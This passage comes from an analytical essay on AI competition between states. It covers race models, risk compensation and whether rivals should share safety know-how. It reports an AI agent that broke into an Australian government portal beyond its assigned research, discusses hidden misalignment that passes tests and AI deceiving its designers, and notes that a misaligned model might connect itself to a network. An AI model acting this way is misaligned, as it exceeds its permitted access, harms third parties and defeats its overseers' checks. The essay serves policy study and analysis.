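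*The Manhattan Trap* challenges that combination of beliefs. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but takes no position on how likely loss of control is. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. So a government that sets S high because the AI could overwhelm its army has to set C high as well.

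*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, because other states could build their own systems and keep up if AI improved gradually. In theory, people are also most likely to lose control of AI when progress is very rapid, so the assumptions that raise s tend to raise m too. A government that believes in the military danger therefore needs a separate reason to dismiss the danger of losing control. Alignment might turn out to be easy even during rapid progress, so m could still be small.

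### When misalignment does not disarm the rival

The comparison so far assumes that a misaligned AI is useless to its government. In practice, a system might follow orders well enough to help subdue a neighbour and still cause a disaster later. Let u be the chance that the rival manages to subdue the neighbour with a poorly controlled AI. The neighbour then prefers control when:

(s − u)S < mC

If u is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, the left side falls from 12 to 6. The neighbour now prefers control even when m is only 0.1. Misalignment protects the neighbour only to the extent that it keeps the rival from using the AI.

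The danger also depends on whether the rival notices the misalignment. The missile command will probably keep a model off the network if it openly ignores instructions, but may connect one that behaves well in every test. Suppose a misaligned model has a 50% chance of causing a disaster once connected, and none before. If there is a 10% chance that the command connects it, m is 0.05 and the expected loss is 5. If the chance is 90%, m is 0.45 and the expected loss is 45. A controlled AI has an expected loss of 12, which is between the two.

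The neighbour should therefore fear hidden misalignment much more than open disobedience. According to Rendall and colleagues, a superintelligence with its own goals would have reason to deceive its designers, and experts disagree about whether the designers would detect this in time. The example also assumes that a disconnected model is harmless, which may not be true if the model can connect itself to a network.

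Finally, the neighbour can bargain with a government. If the rival used its controlled AI to make a demand, the neighbour might give in and lose 30 instead of 60. With s still at 0.2, its expected loss would then be 6. Giving in limits the loss only if the neighbour trusts the rival to stop there. With an uncontrolled AI, the neighbour might not know what the system's goals were or whether any concession would make it stop.

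### Where researchers stand

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned artificial general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks, and that an aligned one would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques are likely to increase the risk of misuse, but that some approaches could in principle reduce misalignment without making misuse easier. They recommend making models robust to manipulation, using controls that limit the harm a misaligned system can do, and above all good governance.

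Their question is about humanity as a whole, so they do not need to rank the outcomes from one country's point of view. A neighbour does, because it could be the victim of misuse while the rival's citizens prospered. For the neighbour, the most valuable measures are those that lower m without raising s. Technical controls may not always do this, because a monitor that lets the missile command work safely with a model it does not fully trust also gives the command a more usable weapon.

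Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the argument to competition between the United States and China. They list falling behind a rival and triggering a war as familiar dangers of an arms race, and loss of control as a new one. A state that gained a decisive advantage could stand at the top of a world hierarchy, but if it lost control of its AI, the AI could take that position instead. They call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete". They also warn that states bent on power could cause a catastrophe even with aligned systems.

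*The Manhattan Trap* treats war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home as successive barriers that a state would have to overcome to win a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman prefer an outcome that the comparison leaves out, in which neither country builds such a system. Both sS and mC would then be close to zero. They think states would choose mutual restraint if they could verify it, and that a superintelligence project would be distinct enough from civilian AI to make verification possible. But if restraint fails, the neighbour still has to decide which kind of rival AI it would rather face.

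Some people rank defeat by a rival as worse than a shared disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who reason this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind, which they compare to global Russian roulette.

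The same ranking can apply to a rival's AI, although the slogan was about which risks a country should take itself. If the neighbour sets S at 150 and C at 100, with s at 0.2, its expected loss from a controlled AI is 30. It would then prefer a misaligned AI if the chance of disaster were below 30%. With s at 0.6, that threshold would rise to 90%.

The best reason for setting S so high is the possibility of permanent rule by a hostile power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely for superintelligence, feared that it could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, given what a superintelligence could do to coerce and manipulate people. Aschenbrenner still saw misalignment as a danger. He thought that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to spend more time on alignment, then negotiate international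 safety rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes that China would not go to war to stop it and that an American government would prioritize safety once it was ahead. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. These objections concern whether the plan would work. They do not show that someone who fears permanent tyranny more than extinction is mistaken, because that depends on values as well as probabilities. But a government would need to be confident that the tyranny would be permanent, since a conquered people can still hope for a change of regime.

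### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, broke into an Australian government website. According to documents released to the country's parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

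The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

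This is a case of misalignment. The agent was competent enough to break in, but OpenAI wanted research and had not asked it to do so. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company told the BBC it learned of the breach in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity". The agent was still working on its assigned task, so the case is no evidence that it had any larger goal.

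The breach did little direct harm, and it provides little evidence about whether a far stronger system would cause a catastrophe. But it shows that misalignment in one country can harm another even before a developer releases a product, so a rival that keeps an unreliable model in its laboratory has not necessarily protected its neighbours.

The slow response may matter more than the data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible Australian agency until 10 September. It used an address meant for public tips, and staff did not see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and how OpenAI gave notice.

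Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. Suppose instead that the missile command's model broke into the neighbour's air-defence network while researching the weather. The neighbour would see an intrusion by a hostile state. If the command took almost three months to discover and explain what had happened, the neighbour might already have retaliated. So m should include the chance that a misaligned AI starts a war by accident, which requires much less capability than taking over the world.

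### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military began preparing to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

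*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the answer in the military's usual report format, which apparently made the mistake look authoritative.

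Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific headquarters responded to its questions.

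On the published evidence, this was an error and not misalignment. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was pursuing a goal other than answering the analyst's question, so a more obedient model could have made the same mistake. A more accurate model, or a rule that someone check the sources before the report went out, might have prevented it. Schuler notes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

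Biddle argues the incident deserves more attention than rogue AI because it brought two nuclear powers close to conflict while a human was directly supervising the system. The near miss is good evidence that ordinary errors can be dangerous, but weaker evidence against worrying about misalignment, since the Medicare breach was also real and also did not require a malicious machine.

Errors complicate the neighbour's comparison because control does not eliminate them. It could even make them more common, if a government that trusts its AI to obey uses it for more military decisions. Let e be the extra chance of an accidental war that results from this wider use, and E the neighbour's loss in that war. The neighbour then prefers control when:

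sS + eE < mC

If e is 0.05 and E is 100, the left side rises from 12 to 17, so control is better only if m exceeds 17%, up from 12%.

### Misuse by an Iran-linked user

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a case in which AI endangered another state by doing what its user wanted. According to Schuler, someone linked to Iran had used Claude to collect information on American naval forces. Claude helped build software that could identify and track naval positions from public data, and researched weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity.

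| Incident | Did the AI do what its user wanted? | Type of problem | Would an AI more obedient to its user have helped the country at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the Medicare portal | No. The user wanted research, and the agent broke in. | Misalignment | Yes, probably |
| False report about the Chinese ship | It tried to, but misidentified the cargo. | Error | Probably not |
| Tracking of US naval forces | Yes | Misuse | No |

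The US Navy would have been safer if Claude had disobeyed this user. But Claude also answers to Anthropic, and a model that followed Anthropic's wishes more reliably would have refused to help. A government that runs its own model can make itself the only party the model answers to. The people that government targets would then have to depend on its restraint or on the model's unreliability.

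## Does safer AI lead competing states to take more risk?

Better alignment makes an accident less likely each time a government uses an AI system. The government may respond by using more systems or giving them more dangerous work, which economists call risk compensation. If the effect is strong enough, a neighbour could face more accidents after a breakthrough in alignment than before it.

### Evidence from car safety

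The best-known study of risk compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's, of the safety rules the United States imposed on cars in the 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he compared the lives that engineers expected the new devices to save with the actual change in the highway death rate. The evidence was "broadly consistent" with drivers taking somewhat more risk. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) reports his conclusion that extra deaths outside the car, for example among pedestrians, offset the lives saved inside it. Robertson disputed this and cited other studies in which the devices had saved many lives.

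Most later research found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths by less than the government had estimated, but found no significant sign of compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not clearly rise, although a few versions of the analysis showed an increase.

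In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) think many researchers still underestimate risk compensation. Crash tests and police reports suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole populations suggest about 10%. They attribute the gap largely to research that ignores how drivers respond and who chooses to wear a belt. But the gap may also arise because a belt law changes the habits of only some drivers. If belts cut a wearer's risk by 45% and a law raises their use from 50% to 70%, deaths fall by only about 12% even if nobody drives differently.

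Compensation seems stronger in competitive racing. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries but increased the number of accidents per race. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

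Rival states are more like racing drivers than commuters because they lose something by falling behind. The comparison is loose because a racing driver bears much of the harm from a crash, while an AI accident in one country might mainly hurt another.

### The break-even point

Suppose a rival government deploys 10 AI systems, each with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The expected number of accidents that year is 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. If better alignment cuts the risk per system to 4%, the expected number falls to 0.4 with the same 10 systems. But if the government now trusts the systems enough to deploy 40 of them, the expected number rises to 40 × 0.04 = 1.6.

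Let N₀ and p₀ be the number of systems and the risk per system before the improvement, and N₁ and p₁ the same quantities afterwards. Expected accidents fall only if:

N₁ / N₀ < p₀ / p₁

Here the risk per system falls by a factor of 2.5, so expected accidents would return to their original level if the government deployed 25 systems. If it deployed 20, the extra systems would cancel part of the benefit, but the neighbour would still be safer, with 0.8 expected accidents.

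The government might also move the same 10 systems from scheduling maintenance to tracking foreign submarines, where each accident would do more harm. The test must then include the average harm per accident, h. Expected harm falls only if N₁p₁h₁ is less than N₀p₀h₀.

The risk also depends on whether the systems fail together. Suppose the government goes from 10 systems, each with a 10% chance of an accident, to 40 systems with a 4% chance each. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 65% to 80%. If all the systems share one flaw and fail together, that chance falls from 10% to 4%, although a failure now involves 40 systems. In that case, the larger force would be less likely to cause a catastrophe that a single system could cause.

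The government may have chosen sensibly even if accidents increase. It could have kept 10 systems and had the lower risk, so it presumably values the work of the other 30. But the neighbour bears some of the risk and gets none of that work, which is the main reason to worry about risk compensation between states. Competition is another reason, because each state's deployments may push the other to deploy more.

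### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so safety slows the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

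A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

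s = μ / (en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

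| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the performance lost per unit of safety has the same effect on the game as doubling μ, so it would cut the risk from 50% or 67% in the first row to the figures in the last row. In this model, better safety knowledge that lowers the alignment tax therefore makes the race safer.

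The model cannot produce the opposite result. The winner always uses its AI, so better safety cannot lead a team to deploy a system that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can wait before deploying a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows more, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits may learn more, and at the highest level of knowledge it can deploy without any risk.

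The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the level of enmity, but both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Because e is below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In Stafford and colleagues' two example cases, one state starts a level ahead and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Working through the model with their settings gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

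| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Moderate enmity (e = 0.3) | High enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Between moderate rivals, cutting the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely. At 25%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the other catches up. At 19%, the leader uses the weaker version immediately, and both switch to the powerful one if the other catches up. Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk, but at 10% it is still well above what it was at 25%.

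Between bitter rivals, each improvement in AI safety lowers the risk, because both states were already using the powerful version. Better safety knowledge therefore raises total risk when it persuades states to deploy AI they had been holding back, and lowers it when they would have deployed that AI anyway.

These results assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither would abandon on its own. The effect persisted in versions of the model with a third competitor, with disasters that hurt only the state responsible, and with a technology that never becomes fully safe.

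Stafford and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. They noted in 2022 that major powers had held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Partial progress on safety might convince governments that the weapons were safe enough to use when the risks were still substantial.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh with similar implications. Two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Keeping a steady pace is also harder if the firms can hide their capabilities.

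*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two states in which safety improves with time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of learning about safety. If λ is 0.1 a year, the expression reaches 50% after about seven years, and doubling λ would halve that time. But faster learning helps only if the states take the time to learn. The model treats λ as fixed and equal for both sides, so it cannot show what happens when one state invests more in safety than the other.

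### States that fall behind

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state far behind may give up, and one that has caught up can compete with a version of the technology it understands well. A state in between is more dangerous because it has some chance of winning if it cuts corners on safety and little chance otherwise. This happens when enmity is high and even the trailing state's cruder technology works fairly well. The leader may then take more risk too, hoping to end the race before the trailing state causes a disaster.

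*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar behaviour in people and found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models. In its description of the game, two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice always earns more at first, but each unsafe choice the eventual winner has made raises its chance of a setback. The language models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

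The experiment supports the idea that a competitor who is behind takes more risks, but it is weak evidence about how governments behave. Its players were not responsible for anyone's security, and the setback hurt only the winner, whereas a state's AI accident could also harm its rival.

### What rivals know about each other

States also take risks because they are unsure how far ahead a rival is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt the game of Armstrong and colleagues to two states and add an element of luck. Each state again has a capability x, chooses a safety level s and achieves a performance of k = x − s. But the better performer does not always win. State 1 wins with probability:

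e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game, and enmity again reduces what the loser gets.

Disaster usually becomes more likely as m rises, because a state can then greatly improve its chance of winning by sacrificing a little safety. Publishing both states' capabilities can lower or raise the risk, since the states compete less if they learn that they are far apart but may both cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

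Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its forces quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If the Americans had known the true numbers, they might have felt less need to hurry.

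The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly. It went ahead with its first test in 1945 even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a risk their calculations had shown to be improbable.

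These cases make the mechanisms plausible but do not test them, because the examples were chosen to fit the model. The missile race was also dangerous mainly because it was an arms build-up, not because missiles might cause an accident that harmed both sides.

Better safety knowledge lowers the risk in this model too if it lets a state make its AI safe with less loss of performance, since the state then gains less by skimping on safety. As in Armstrong and colleagues' game, the winner always deploys the technology, so the model cannot represent cases where it becomes just safe enough to use.

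### How alignment differs from a seat belt

Alignment can encourage a government to deploy AI in two ways. It lowers the chance of an accident, and it makes the system more useful to that government, for the same reasons that obedient AI is effective as force and as a threat. A seat belt, by contrast, protects a driver without making the trip more valuable.

Suppose the missile command gains G if a system works and loses L if it causes an accident, which happens with probability p. Deployment is worthwhile if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or:

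p < G / (G + L)

If L is 100 and G is 5, the command will accept a risk of up to 4.8%, so it won't deploy a system with a 10% risk. Suppose a new alignment method lowers the risk only to 9% but raises G to 20, because the system follows complicated orders much better. The command will then accept a risk of up to 17%, so it deploys the system. The neighbour's risk from this system rises from zero to 9%, even though the system is slightly safer.

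Alignment may also make losing the race worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in their model can be high because the states are bitter rivals or because the technology gives the winner a large advantage. A rival that can direct its AI has a larger advantage than one that cannot. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, this could move two states from the moderate column of the table to the high one. If alignment cut the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 10% but also raised enmity from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of disaster would rise from 4% to 11%.

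Reliable systems would probably make the race more decisive too. If AI often behaves unpredictably, a state with better technology may still lose through bad luck. As luck matters less, m rises, and states are more tempted to cut corners on other kinds of safety.

The same reasoning could undermine mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer that nobody races and race only because they expect others to. Suppose a state rates winning 40 points above mutual restraint and losing control 100 points below it. Restraint is the better choice if the risk of losing control is above 29%. If alignment cut that risk from 40% to 10%, the state would rather race even if it could trust its rival to hold back. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The risk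 of war and the danger of concentrated power at home would still give both sides reasons for restraint.

There are two strong arguments against expecting so much compensation. The first is that governments may already be deploying whatever AI they have, as the Pentagon's stated preference for speed over perfect alignment suggests. Such a government is like the bitter rivals in the table. Safer systems would reduce the danger it poses, unless it also deployed many more of them.

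Not all alignment slows a developer down. The race models assume that a team must give up performance to gain safety. If a method such as RLHF has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance, a team that skimps on it falls behind, so competition pushes everyone to use it. The models are a better fit for precautions such as months of testing, limits on what a system can do without approval, or a decision to delay a launch. A state could adopt the best alignment training available and still race recklessly by cutting these precautions.

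Nobody has measured how much more risk governments take when AI becomes safer. The car studies suggest that extra risk-taking often offsets only part of a safety gain, and the models show only when it could offset all of it. A neighbour could learn more from how quickly the rival expands its use of AI after a safety improvement than from the improvement alone.

### What the models leave out

Each model treats a state or team as a single decision-maker. Emery-Xu and colleagues do let governments differ in how much they fear a disaster, and assume that democracies fear it more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy cuts more corners on safety when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. But real decisions also involve companies, ministries and voters. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the two sides wanted different levels of caution. Rendall and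 colleagues observe that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Rivalry can therefore weaken safety rules at home even before the military decides to deploy a system.

The models also leave out espionage. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare secret and public capabilities, but spies usually bring back partial and unreliable information. They can also steal the technology itself. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A state that expects its rival to steal its work may see little point in waiting, since its lead could disappear in the meantime.

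States in these models also can't choose to spend more to move faster. Stafford and colleagues fix the rate of progress and make research free, while Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's budget. But competition can affect spending as well as deployment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

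Finally, all three main models end with one winner or one disaster, but AI has so far improved through many releases, and developers have been able to learn from accidents that did limited harm. If progress stays gradual, being first matters less, so states have less reason to risk using an unsafe system. But gradual progress would also give them many chances to decide that the latest version is safe enough to use a little more widely, which is how the rival in the first example could go from 10 systems to 40.

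## Should a state help a rival make its AI safer?

A state that fears accidents with a rival's AI could try to prevent them by sharing what it knows about safety. But sharing this knowledge might also give the rival a more dependable weapon and more confidence to use it. The United States faced a similar choice during and after the Cold War, when it had to decide whether to tell other nuclear powers how it kept its weapons from going off without orders.

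### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The crew that looks after a weapon can move it, service it and mount it on a missile, but cannot arm it without a code that the leadership withholds until it decides to fire. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces would have fired some of them in a war.

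The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were close to ordinary combination locks. Later designs sit deep inside the warhead, where a thief cannot easily reach them, and can shut the weapon down after too many wrong codes. An engineer could explain a combination lock to a foreign colleague in an afternoon, but a modern PAL is much harder to explain because its fit depends on how the warhead works.

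The political scientist Peter Feaver described controlling nuclear weapons as an "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always work when the leadership orders their use and never otherwise. A permissive action link (PAL) addresses the "never" requirement.

Feaver worried that locks would encourage a state to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A government that fears theft or mutiny may store its warheads away from its missiles. It then needs hours or days to assemble the weapons, which gives other states some warning and its own leaders time to discover that an alarm was false. If locks removed the fear of mutiny, the same government might hand assembled weapons to units in the field. A rogue officer would be less likely to fire one, but the leadership could fire them all within minutes of a mistaken warning.

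### Four American decisions

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines four occasions when the United States could have shared its methods for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure.

| Country | Years | What the United States could offer | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic locks | Shared them |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex locks | Withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Withheld them |
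| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Shared them |

The balance of motives for and against sharing cannot explain why the United States treated the four countries differently. It had a reason to share because an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war. Its reasons not to share were the political damage from helping a rival, the risk of improving the rival's weapons, and Feaver's worry about readiness. Ding found that the motives for sharing outweighed those against it in all four cases, including the two in which the United States refused.

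Ding's explanation is technical trust. Weapons engineers learn much of their craft by practice and cannot write all of it down. To share a complex lock with another state, they have to work alongside its engineers and discuss warheads without revealing how to build better ones. They can do this only if each side has learned from earlier joint work what the other will ask and where it will stop. American and Russian scientists had built such a relationship. The basic locks of the early 1960s needed far less trust because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, they were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

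Russia and China make the most useful comparison, since the technology was complex in both cases and the decisions fell in roughly the same years. In the Chinese case, specialists on both sides seem to have had goodwill. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who took part in the contacts, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as eager to resume the collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange in the mid-1990s, but it collapsed in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying.

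Still, according to RAND, American policymakers saw Feaver's fear as a reason not to give PALs to Pakistan. They expected that with greater control over launches, Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the overall risk. Ding's study suggests that this consideration did not outweigh the others, even for Pakistan. The precedent therefore supports the fear only in part, because it shows that a government may hesitate to make a rival's weapons safer, but not that this hesitation usually decides whether it helps.

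Four decisions by one country are also a small sample, and they concern why the United States shared or withheld its methods. Feaver's argument depends on a separate question, whether a country that received locks then raised its readiness.

Rivals build technical trust slowly and can easily lose it. China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. By 2026, strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, but for an unofficial dialogue.

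### RAND's warning about AI

RAND applied the nuclear precedent to AI in its January 2025 commentary. What was then the US government's AI Safety Institute wanted developers worldwide to adopt good safety practices. RAND agreed that the United States had an interest in the safety of Chinese AI, since China builds and uses some of the world's most advanced systems. But it warned that much safety technology is dual use, meaning that it can be used both to protect and to harm, and it described three ways help with safety could turn into help with capability.

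Some techniques are dual use from the start. RAND's example is RLHF, which works equally well whatever values the raters reward.

Developers can also repurpose a safety tool. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model could help break into computer networks. They build a set of realistic networks and a program that detects whether an attack has succeeded. A developer who wanted a better attacker could train a model on the same networks and use the program to reward it each time it got in.

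The last, less direct route is through interpretability research, in which researchers look inside models largely to find evidence that they are safe enough for their intended use. According to RAND, discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired new designs for the basic building blocks of AI systems, making the new systems more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to developers who cannot buy the best chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

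These routes call for different precautions. A government knows roughly what RLHF does before sharing anything, and it can discuss how to run a cyber evaluation without handing over the test networks. But it cannot predict which findings about the inside of a model will later suggest a better design. If that possibility were enough to justify secrecy, a state would have to keep almost all basic AI research secret. RAND mentions only a few such cases, which is weak support for so broad a restriction.

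RAND also extended the comparison with car safety, saying that sharing the technology of "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". This is risk compensation, and RAND expected it to hurt the United States in three ways. China might become a stronger competitor. It might put AI that was somewhat safer but still unreliable into military service, where a failure could start a crisis. Or it might rely on AI so widely that an accident spread beyond its borders.

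The help could make China a stronger competitor even if nothing goes wrong. The other two dangers are greatest when the help is just enough to persuade China to deploy a system that still fails often.

### Why RAND prefers nontechnical cooperation

RAND recommended that the United States talk to Chinese experts early, so that the two sides would know each other if they later needed to cooperate urgently. It drew this lesson from the history of permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons. It credited earlier engagement for the success with the Soviet Union and blamed the lack of it for the failures with China and Pakistan. Ding's cases support the lesson better for Russia after 1994 than for the Soviet Union in 1961, when the locks were simple.

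But RAND thought it safer to keep these talks off technical matters. It suggested comparing risk-management frameworks, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The two sides could also discuss red lines, meaning levels of ability or dangerous behaviour that should cause greater concern, and if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specific precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

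The United States might learn as much as China from working together on AI safety. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials had discussed it but not decided how to do it. China had no official national counterpart to the American institute, but RAND noted that several Chinese organisations did similar work and that some of their senior staff had called for international cooperation.

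Nontechnical advice can still make a rival bolder. If the neighbour shows the missile command how to run a good system for reporting AI faults, the command could find and correct its model's faults sooner, then trust the model with more. RAND acknowledged that some nontechnical topics could have the same effect as seatbelts and brakes, which can embolden drivers. It still argued for discussing these topics because they are unlikely to reveal the most sensitive technical details.

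### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues take a less cautious view of technical work in their 2025 paper, which examines which kinds of technical safety research geopolitical rivals could share at an acceptable risk. Rivals have a long history of technical cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to verify nuclear agreements, and American and Russian agencies run the International Space Station as partners. In AI, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Their governments have cooperated much less, although in November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

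The paper sets out four risks. Joint safety research might advance AI capabilities for everyone, or advance the rival's more than one's own. It might expose secrets about other technologies, since researchers need to know a power grid's weaknesses to estimate how well an AI could attack it. It might also let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

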